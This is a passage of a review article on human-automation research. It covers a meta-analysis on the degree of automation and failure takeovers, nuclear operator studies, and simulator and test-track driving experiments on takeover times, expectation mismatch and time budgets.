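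The 18 experiments covered very different tasks, so the researchers needed a common measure of "more automation". They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

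In each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with better performance, −1 if every increase goes with worse performance, and 0 if there is no consistent direction. Two conditions received different performance ranks only if their difference was statistically significant. Suppose a study compares three degrees of automation, and people do best with the highest and tie on the other two. Performance is better with more automation in two of the three pairs of conditions and tied in the third, so tau is 0.82 after a correction for ties.

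| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

Automation improved routine performance more strongly and consistently than it worsened performance after a failure. In five of the nine experiments with a takeover, people did worse as automation increased, but not in the other four. Tau measures the direction of an effect and not its size, so nobody can use the average of −0.34 to work out how many more takeovers fail, or as the *p* in a calculation of harm.

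Designers most often cite the finding about what happens when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggested that people who still choose the action themselves understand the situation better, and advised designers who worry about takeovers to leave people some part in deciding and acting. They found no safe middle level of the kind Endsley and Kiris had proposed, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

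The −0.90 is based on little evidence. According to the study-by-study results in the meta-analysis, only two of the six experiments measured a takeover, with taus of −0.82 and −1.00, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both. The boundary is plausible and agrees with the navigation experiment, but it needed testing by other researchers.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) trained 204 students to keep aircraft from passing too close to each other in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the automation only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would come too close. For the rest, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. The three half-hour scenarios contained 30 conflicts, and both kinds of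 automation missed the same six.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, but they did not miss measurably more of these conflicts themselves. Students who only had highlighting raised more false alarms, so keeping a person in the decision can also bring back human errors.

Griffiths and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that students became slower to take over when their trust in the automation rose above its usual level. That effect did not appear in the new experiment, which used the same automation for half the participants. Across both groups, students caught more of the conflicts the automation missed when their own trust rose, and fewer when their fatigue or workload rose. The workload result fits poorly with the common explanation that people fail because automation leaves them too little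 to do.

### Professional crews in a simulated nuclear plant

Plant operators train for years and work in crews, unlike students in a laboratory, who learn a task in an afternoon. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

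Jamieson and Skraaning had made a wider case in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), based on older studies connected with Norway's Halden Reactor Project. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers found 17 moments in the data when operators had probably fallen out of the loop. After experts examined these moments, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how participants handled failures. This is weak evidence about crews, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

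They also tried to rank six realistic plant scenarios by their degree of automation, counting how many automatic devices were involved, how long these ran and how often people had to replace them. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. This is a serious problem for applying the meta-analysis to a real plant, where dozens of controllers and protective systems act at once and a designer cannot easily say which of two arrangements is "more automated".

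Their list of six experiments with professional or military participants, two of them their own, shows no case in which awareness or performance after a failure got worse as automation increased. Several of the six did not measure both. For one of them, a study of airline pilots that the 2014 meta-analysis had cited as an example of the trade-off, the list gives no result for performance after a failure.

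Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults, and does not itself fail, could well improve their response. The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various readings were at that moment, which they could know without knowing whether a valve was open or shut. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews per condition might have been too few to reveal a difference. Operators also rated the procedures as harder with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

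Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this. They pointed out that questionnaire scores had changed with the scenario, and that similar methods had produced the expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory. Their formal reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), kept their sceptical conclusion. They also hold that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so results from simple systems cannot simply be scaled up to complex ones. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open and want more experiments with professionals.

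The dispute depends largely on what counts as a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the question and used three aviation safety events to argue that the usual definition is too narrow. The definition matters for takeovers because a driver also has to take over when a car that has not broken down meets a lane closure it cannot handle. An experiment limited to broken equipment would leave out many real cases. In the nuclear experiment, though, the procedure system neither broke down nor reached its limits, and it did not give the work back to the crew, so the experiment is better evidence about automation as a helper in an emergency than about takeovers. The 2024 paper drew fifteen commentaries, and one commentator recommended Bayesian statistics for the next round because they can measure how strongly the data favour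 "no effect", whereas a non-significant result in a small sample may mean only that the sample was small.

### Students, short sessions and planted failures

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. A student who has practised a task for an hour has no long-standing skill to lose, so these experiments cannot show skill decay. Students also lack an expert's sense that a reading looks wrong, which may make them worse than professionals at noticing a failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, checked whether findings from novices carry over by running three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

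The sessions are also short. Two hours is long enough to show a vigilance decrement, and Parasuraman's participants changed their behaviour in about 20 minutes. But a laboratory session cannot show how a year of trouble-free use changes a person's habits, so these experiments may understate the effect Bainbridge feared most.

Planted failures probably shift results in the same direction. The air traffic automation failed in 20% of conflicts, and people who see a machine fail several times in an afternoon have good reason to keep checking it. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which observers looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. Targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials. When targets were more common, people reported more of them but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity did not fall with time, which suggests that expectation accounted for much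 of the difference. An operator who has never seen a failure may need much stronger evidence to believe that the first one is real.

Experimenters include so many failures because they need enough of them to analyze. Together, the 204 students faced 6,120 conflicts in 306 hours of simulated work, and the automation failed on 1,224. If it had failed once in 1,000 conflicts, which would still be poor for a safety-critical system, there would have been only about six failures, too few to compare two designs.

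## Driving experiments where the car asks the driver to take over

Bainbridge's argument implies that a person who was doing something else when the alarm sounded will take over worse than someone already in control, and will do better if given more time to take over. Level 3 cars put drivers in that position, and researchers have tested these predictions mostly in driving simulators. In the usual experiment, a simulated car drives itself along a motorway while the participant does another task. An alarm then signals the participant to take over, often because something is blocking the lane ahead, and the researchers record how soon and how well the participant responds.

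### A crash hidden by the car in front

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, put 32 BMW employees in one of the company's simulators, a complete car on a moving platform. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it sounded an alarm. Participants did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console, with a score displayed to keep them absorbed.

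After about 14 minutes, a tone and a dashboard icon signaled the driver to take over. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash, five seconds ahead for half the participants and seven seconds ahead for the others. Drivers could brake to a stop or steer into the empty middle lane. A separate group came upon the same crash while driving by hand, with no alarm.

Drivers given five seconds to take over reacted sooner than drivers given seven. On average, they first braked deliberately after 2.06 seconds and first steered deliberately after 2.27 seconds, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 seconds for the seven-second group. The drivers with seven seconds therefore spent part of the extra time deciding what to do and part of it on the manoeuvre. Those with five seconds braked more often and checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of them made needless full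 stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

Gold and colleagues also measured the highest combined acceleration from braking and steering in each takeover, because a car becomes unstable as it nears the limit of its tyres' grip.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
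| Taking over from the automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Driving by hand throughout | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over still manoeuvred about twice as hard as manual drivers who had five, as Bainbridge would have expected. The evidence that seven seconds is better than five is weaker, because the difference in acceleration between the two takeover groups was not statistically significant. The groups were also small, with 28 people in the takeover groups and 13 in the manual groups after exclusions, and all of them worked for a carmaker.

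Later experimenters nevertheless adopted seven seconds as their usual time budget.

### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They recorded one mean takeover time for each experimental condition, which gave 520 means. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some later papers, including the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, describe them as 520 takeover cases, but each value is the average for a group, so the range for individual drivers must be at least as wide and is probably much wider.

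The researchers first compared conditions within the same experiment that differed in only one factor, so that they could attribute the difference in takeover time to that factor. The table lists the average change in mean takeover time. An asterisk marks effects based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in the experiment | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
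| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

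Zhang and colleagues also looked for correlations across all the studies and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison. The three methods agreed on the direction of the main effects but not on their size. In the model, an attentive driver reading a fixed screen who hears an alarm in an urgent situation takes over in 2.15 seconds on average. Holding the device raises this to 2.71 seconds, an increase of 0.56 seconds rather than 1.33. Because the model multiplies times instead of adding to them, the same device causes a longer delay in a less urgent situation, where the driver is slower to begin with.

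The correlations can mislead when read alone. For example, drivers took over faster when they had to make a more complex response, such as choosing between braking and steering. Experimenters tended to put complex choices in urgent scenarios, and the urgency probably made drivers respond faster.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on braking, between how quickly a driver can act and how quickly the driver has reason to act. When a collision is close, drivers respond almost as fast as they can. When there is time, they check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and work out what is happening before they take control. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The same distinction may explain why the researchers found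 no consistent effect of age, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers have slower reflexes, but may take over promptly out of caution.

Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget, so designers may mistake a quick response for evidence that the budget is long enough. In a test with a five-second budget, most drivers will respond in about two seconds, but they do so because they have only five, and some will brake and swerve as Gold's participants did.

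Practice also probably makes takeover times shorter in the laboratory than on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through more than one condition, so many of the averages include people who had recently practised. An owner whose car has never asked them to take over is closer to a participant on the first trial, who took about a second longer. Zhang and colleagues suggested that preparing and training drivers might achieve more than new kinds of alarm.

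Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most of the studies left out participants who never responded, since they had no takeover time to record, so the reported means are too short. The analysis also covers only how quickly drivers took over, and the researchers warned against using it to estimate crash risk or to set a single safe time budget for all cars.

### Takeovers without an emergency

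A Level 3 driver may also have to take over when there is no emergency, for example because the motorway exit is two kilometres ahead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied such transitions with 26 drivers, who either monitored the system or read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated car travelled at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic and issued takeover requests every 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. They were slower, and differed more from each other, when they had been reading.

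The researchers had also reviewed earlier experiments. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median driver took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over without time pressure than with it, depending on the task.

A driver who took 25.7 seconds to take over may not have needed that long. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) describes the simulator procedure. Participants were told to obey a request only when they felt it was safe, and the automation switched off only when they pressed a button on a central touch screen. Timing therefore ended only after a deliberate sequence of actions, whereas Gold and colleagues stopped timing at the first firm movement of the wheel or brake. Experiments with emergencies show how fast people can act under pressure, while these show how long people take at their own pace. A time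 budget has to allow for something between the two, which neither kind of experiment measures directly.

*Transition to Manual* also compared the simulator with real driving. Twelve drivers who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove a Tesla Model S on British motorways with a safety driver beside them. An extra screen showed the same takeover requests as in the simulator. The median time to resume manual control was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator, and the slowest times were 15.41 and 25.75 seconds, respectively. The simulator alone does not explain the gap, because the road drivers had also received extra driver training and could take over with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk instead of a screen button.

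Eriksson and colleagues found strong correlations between takeover times in the simulator and on the road, and concluded that simulators are valid for comparing conditions even if their absolute times differ. They matched drivers by age, sex and experience, but then sorted both lists of times from shortest to longest before correlating them. Two sorted lists always rise together, so a high correlation shows that the times are spread out in a similar way. It cannot show that a condition which slows drivers in a simulator also slows them on the road. The useful evidence is that both settings had a few very slow drivers.

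In the university's account, Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from emergency experiments, could make routine transitions stressful and lead drivers to swerve or brake harshly for no reason. A hard swerve may be worth the risk in an emergency, but on the way to a motorway exit it endangers other road users, which the car could have avoided by asking the driver earlier.

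### Budgets that are too short or too long

Earlier requests also have drawbacks. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U relation between the time budget and takeover outcomes. Outcomes improve as the budget grows, until drivers have enough time to understand the road and manoeuvre calmly. Beyond that point, safety hardly improves and outcomes slowly get worse because the takeover becomes inefficient.

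Wan and Wu, one of the teams in the review, tested six time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found ten seconds acceptable. Tanshi and Söffker judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Older people in an experiment by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. The right budget depends on the speed, the driver and what the researchers count as a good outcome.

The inverted U is a qualitative hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure it. Their curve combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to remain high even when the time budget is longer than needed. Too little time can cause a crash, while too much mostly reduces comfort, with some loss of efficiency. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose the longer budget, unless requests come so early and so often that drivers start to ignore them.

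Liang's team also studied how much time drivers should have left once they have taken control. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people each made nine takeovers at 100 km/h in a simulator, always with seven seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that participants did beforehand. Results were best when drivers had five or six seconds left after their first deliberate action. Nobody crashed, but most people wanted more than seven seconds. On average, a driver who took three seconds to respond wanted about 8.7 seconds in total.

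This experiment can't establish that five or six seconds is the best buffer. Every driver had the same seven-second budget, so anyone with five or six seconds left had responded within one or two. Those drivers may have done better because they were more alert, were more skilled, or faced an easier scenario. The design also couldn't show whether a buffer of eight or ten seconds would have been better. To isolate the buffer's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign different budgets to drivers with similar takeover times.

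The team proposed a car that predicts each driver's takeover time and adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. This rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with 13% less average error, but nobody has yet driven with it. It also gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones, which a better rule would avoid. A driver predicted to need 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds in total, while one predicted to need 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40.

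### How well drivers control the car afterwards

Cao, Zhou and colleagues found it difficult to combine results from experiments on Level 3 takeovers because researchers have no standard measures of takeover quality. According to Liang and colleagues, however, two other reviews, by McDonald and colleagues (2019) and by Weaver and DeLucia (2022), both report that the time budget significantly influences takeover time and takeover outcomes, as Gold's experiment also found.

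In the 2025 simulator experiment, drivers in denser traffic braked harder, turned the wheel further and came closer to a collision, with the same seven-second time budget. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but it did not measurably change how hard they braked or steered. Liang and colleagues cite a similar result on traffic from Jin and colleagues, who found that denser traffic made driving more abrupt and less stable with budgets of both seven and ten seconds.

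A driver can also respond at a normal speed and still choose badly. In Zhang's analysis, an alarm on the side of the hazard did not make drivers faster, but it might help them steer the right way, which takeover time does not measure. Experimenters have good reason to put other vehicles in the neighbouring lane, because a careless lane change into an empty lane looks as successful as a careful one.

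### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

In a Level 3 car that drives itself for hours, some drivers will become drowsy or fall asleep, but there is little evidence about them. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness and the length of the automated drive out of their analysis because most papers did not record them, although both probably affect takeover time. They found that people with their eyes closed took an extra 1.19 seconds, but this is weak evidence about sleep because such people may be fully awake.

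Tired drivers may respond worse as well as later. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which fatigued drivers, given five seconds to take over, braked harder than alert ones, made more inappropriate first responses, steered poorer paths and had a higher risk of crashing. A driver who has fallen asleep also has to wake up and may not notice a quiet alarm, so adding a second or two to the average takeover time for awake drivers is unlikely to give a realistic estimate.

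### Designing for the slowest drivers

Most reports of takeover time give a mean, which doesn't show how many drivers will run out of time. Takeover times are skewed, with mostly short times and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, fitted their 520 group means better than a bell curve did. Eriksson and colleagues also treated individual drivers' times as lognormal.

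The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The logarithm of the time then has a variance *σ²* and a mean *μ*:

*σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 3)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472*

*μ = ln(3) − σ² / 2 = 0.987*

The share of drivers who need more than *t* seconds is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above

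*z = (ln(t) − μ) / σ*

About 2.1% of drivers need more than 7 seconds to begin to act (*z* = 2.03), and about 0.27% need more than 10 seconds (*z* ≈ 2.8), the time Mercedes-Benz gives drivers on public roads. In a million takeovers, roughly 21,000 drivers would not have begun to act after 7 seconds, and roughly 2,700 after 10.

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.4% of drivers beyond seven seconds and about two in a million beyond ten. A designer who assumed that distribution would underestimate the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds by a factor of more than a thousand. Allowing only the mean time of three seconds would be worse, since 41% of drivers in the illustration need longer.

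The budget must also include a buffer for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which four seconds was the shortest remaining time that met the researchers' collision target. If every driver needs those four seconds, the same distribution gives much larger shares.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not begun to act | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
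| 7 seconds | 2.1% | 41% |
| 10 seconds | 0.27% | 4.4% |
| 15 seconds | 0.01% | 0.14% |

A small increase in the mean takeover time can greatly increase the share of drivers who respond very slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer mean times also had more varied times, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. If a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the mean and the standard deviation stays at half the mean, the share of drivers who need more than seven seconds rises from 2.1% to about 10.5%.

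The illustration assumes that takeover times vary because some drivers are slower than others. If they vary instead because every driver is occasionally slow, a person who takes over 50 times would have about a 66% chance of needing more than seven seconds at least once. A manufacturer could not solve this by excluding slow drivers.

The real share of very late responses could be lower or higher than this distribution implies. Drivers respond faster when they see danger, so a distribution measured without time pressure exaggerates how many would be late in an emergency. But published times omit people who never responded, and a smooth curve fitted to awake participants leaves out sleepers. If one driver in 200 were asleep and none woke and acted within ten seconds, the share who miss a ten-second budget would rise from 0.27% to about 0.77%. Sleepers would then account for most of the failures,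 and a few more seconds might help few of them. Experiments with 20 or 30 participants are too small to measure such rare cases.

To give 99.9% of drivers in the illustration time to respond and then four more seconds, a car would have to ask them to take over about 15.6 seconds before it reached the problem. At 120 km/h, it would have to recognise the problem some 520 metres ahead. A car may know about a motorway exit or mapped roadworks that far in advance, but a crash hidden by a lorry can appear much later. In those cases no alarm can give the slowest drivers enough time, and the car has to brake or steer to safety if the driver doesn't respond. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about failures that develop faster than an operator can follow.

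## Driving experiments where the car fails without warning

A Level 2 driver cannot count on a takeover request. When the car meets something it can't handle, the driver has to notice the problem, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) distinguishes silent failures from system limitations, which are situations the car was not designed to handle. A manufacturer can tell drivers about a limitation in advance, but on the road the two look the same because the car carries on in both cases.

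### An object behind the car in front

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Its crash figures come from 76 of them, all employees of the carmaker Volvo. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the video of the same 76 drivers second by second.

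Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car along a rural test road at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with hidden controls, so the simulated automation was almost faultless. The researchers told participants to supervise the car continuously and to step in whenever necessary, for example if an object was in the lane. Sixty participants learned this in classroom training and 16 from written instructions. Drivers who looked away for too long got a reminder on the instrument panel, and a more insistent one if they ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they took them off for five seconds.

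After 30 minutes, the XC90 came over a crest and an object appeared in the lane, 206 metres and about 11 seconds ahead. The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and an inflatable replica of a stationary car for others. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane and left it in full view, about 60 metres and three seconds away. The XC90 did not brake, steer or sound an alarm.

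Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. Nearly all the drivers were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. Among those who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, almost half never steered and none braked. All the drivers who avoided the object had begun to steer by about a second before they reached it.

Of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car, 8 hit it, almost the same proportion as the 13 of 46 who hit the garbage bag. The crashes are therefore not explained by the fact that a driver might reasonably run over a bag instead of swerving.

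### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the object but wrongly predicted that the car would avoid it, and a reminder to look at the road cannot correct that prediction. In interviews afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

Participants also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the event. Pipkorn and colleagues left out the four who gave a middling rating and compared the rest.

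| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise, median time before reaching the object | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Start of steering, median time before reaching the object | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds later, or about 16 metres further on at 70 km/h. This fits the idea that they saw the object as early as the others but judged differently what they had to do.

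Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reacts when the prediction is wrong. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows on the driver's retina. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting. The researchers cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for traffic, failed without warning when the vehicle ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

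The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because participants gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit an object without steering may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and collisions as an association. They note, however, that Körber and colleagues manipulated trust in another experiment and also found more collisions when it was high.

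High trust was not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object, and most of the 46 said they had expected the car to act. Inattention may help explain who crashed. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Just before the object first appeared, about 70% of the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road, compared with 86% of the others. Expectation mismatch is therefore a separate cause from looking away at the critical moment, but the two may develop together, because a driver who trusts the car looks at the road less and has less chance to correct a wrong idea of what it can do.

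### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). Drivers under the rule also steered no earlier. With groups this small, the rule's true effect could be anything from lowering the crash rate by about 17 percentage points to raising it by about 25. Holding the wheel does not guarantee a response, but the experiment is too small to rule out a benefit.

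Having hands on the wheel may matter more when the steering fails, because the driver can feel the wheel move and resist it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to take hold of the wheel. These drivers dealt more successfully with a car that silently drifted out of its lane. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found that drivers' response times to steering failures depended on the severity of the failure and how mentally occupied the driver was. Their model, based on these results, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

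### The same object after a warning

Pipkorn's thesis includes a later test-track experiment in which other drivers followed the same kind of swerving car toward the same object. Some had only adaptive cruise control and steered themselves. Others had a system that drove without supervision and issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the object. Nobody in these groups crashed. Drivers who got the 18-second request responded soonest and often braked before the lead car moved aside.

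Alert people could therefore avoid the object, so it is harder to blame the 21 crashes on an impossible test. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the lumberjack effect, in which more automation means worse takeovers. Drivers who could ignore the road entirely did better than drivers who had to supervise, apparently because the car told them when to take over. Pipkorn did not assign drivers at random between the earlier and later experiments, so other differences could have contributed. The request gave drivers both more time and a clear message, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

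This experiment also suggests another explanation for the rough takeovers in the simulator studies. Gold's drivers, for example, had to put down their task and find the wheel while the car was already approaching the crash. Pipkorn argues that part of the poor driving in such studies comes from the time drivers need to get ready, not from a lasting effect of automation. In another of her experiments, 17 drivers were asked to take over five or six seconds before a lead car revealed some roadworks. All of them steered through without hitting a cone, about as well as when they drove by hand, although they had encountered the roadworks before and knew what to expect.

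A takeover request can itself draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Pipkorn gave 30 drivers four requests each on public roads, and in 72% of cases the driver first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. A few drivers switched off the automation without having looked ahead at all. On average, drivers took 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving.

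### Training drivers to expect more or less

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested the expectation account more directly by changing what drivers expected. Their study for the US road safety regulator, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, involved 96 drivers in Virginia. They modified a car so that its steering assistance could be more or less capable, and trained drivers to expect one or the other. The training matched the car for two of the four groups and contradicted it for the other two.

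Participants drove on public roads and then on a closed track, where they did 12 stretches of driving while texting, watching a video or doing neither. On the seventh stretch, either the car steered out of its lane or a slow-moving vehicle suddenly came into view ahead. A safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel.

Drivers trained to expect a capable system took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, regardless of what the car could actually do. Neither the training nor the car's capability affected how fast drivers responded to the surprise. Several drivers in every group did not brake for the slow vehicle and said afterwards that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Like the Volvo drivers, they were looking ahead, but not braking was less reckless in this car because its cruise control could slow for the vehicle in front.

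The unchanged response times count against the expectation account if the training altered what drivers expected at the moment of the surprise. It may not have, because by then the drivers had used the car on public roads and seen how well it steered. Russell and colleagues cite an experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which people who had read a false description of adaptive cruise control gradually corrected their ideas as they used it. The same kind of learning may have misled drivers in the Volvo experiments, who had heard that the car could not handle objects in the lane but then watched it drive perfectly for half an hour.

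After the surprise, Russell's drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, and paid less attention to the texting and the video, but their trust ratings did not change measurably. If people can become much more careful without reporting less trust, trust questionnaires are an imprecise measure of what they expect a car to do. This is another reason to be cautious about the Volvo ratings.

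### Drivers who knew the car would not help

If drivers respond late only because they expect the car to avoid the hazard, those who know it won't should respond as quickly as those driving by hand. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph four times, by hand and with Level 2 automation, both in daylight and after dark. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect hazards. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. Half of these events became real hazards, and in the rest the pedestrian or car stopped in time.

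Drivers using the automation first looked at the real hazards about as early as when they drove by hand, but they braked or steered later. The table gives the average time from when the hazard developed to the first manoeuvre.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
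| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

At 30 mph, a car travels 9 to 14 metres during the delays. With the automation, the time to collision when drivers first acted was also shorter for all three hazards.

Manual drivers often acted before they knew whether a pedestrian would step out, whereas supervising drivers tended to wait. According to the researchers' statistical model, the chance that a typical driver would react after dark to a pedestrian on the right who ended up stopping at the kerb was about 42% in manual driving and about 5% with the automation. Not reacting to someone who stops is harmless in itself, but a driver cannot know in advance who will stop.

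Darkness had less effect. After dark, drivers noticed pedestrians on the left later, but they did not respond measurably later to the real hazards, and darkness did not significantly change the delay from automation.

These drivers had little reason to wait for the car, so a mistaken expectation probably does not explain their delay. Lee and colleagues suggest that steering by hand keeps a driver's eyes and limbs working together, and that supervising the car breaks this link. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking switched it off. Some drivers may therefore have waited to see whether the pedestrian would stop.

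The Leeds drives lasted only about nine minutes, too short for vigilance to decline much. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, whose participants pressed a button when they noticed a hazard. Manual and Level 2 drivers did about equally well overall, but performance fell more steeply over time in Level 2.

### One surprise per driver

Russell's drivers became more careful after being surprised, so researchers can observe each driver unprepared only once. With 76 drivers, the 28% crash rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%. That interval accounts for chance in who took part, but not for differences between the test track and ordinary roads.

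Some of those differences probably made the drivers more likely to crash. They worked for the company whose car they were testing, which may have increased their trust in it, and they knew they were in an experiment, with a researcher sitting behind them. Other differences probably made a crash less likely. The road was empty, so drivers had room to swerve, and they had used the system for only half an hour, whereas an owner may have had years of trouble-free driving.

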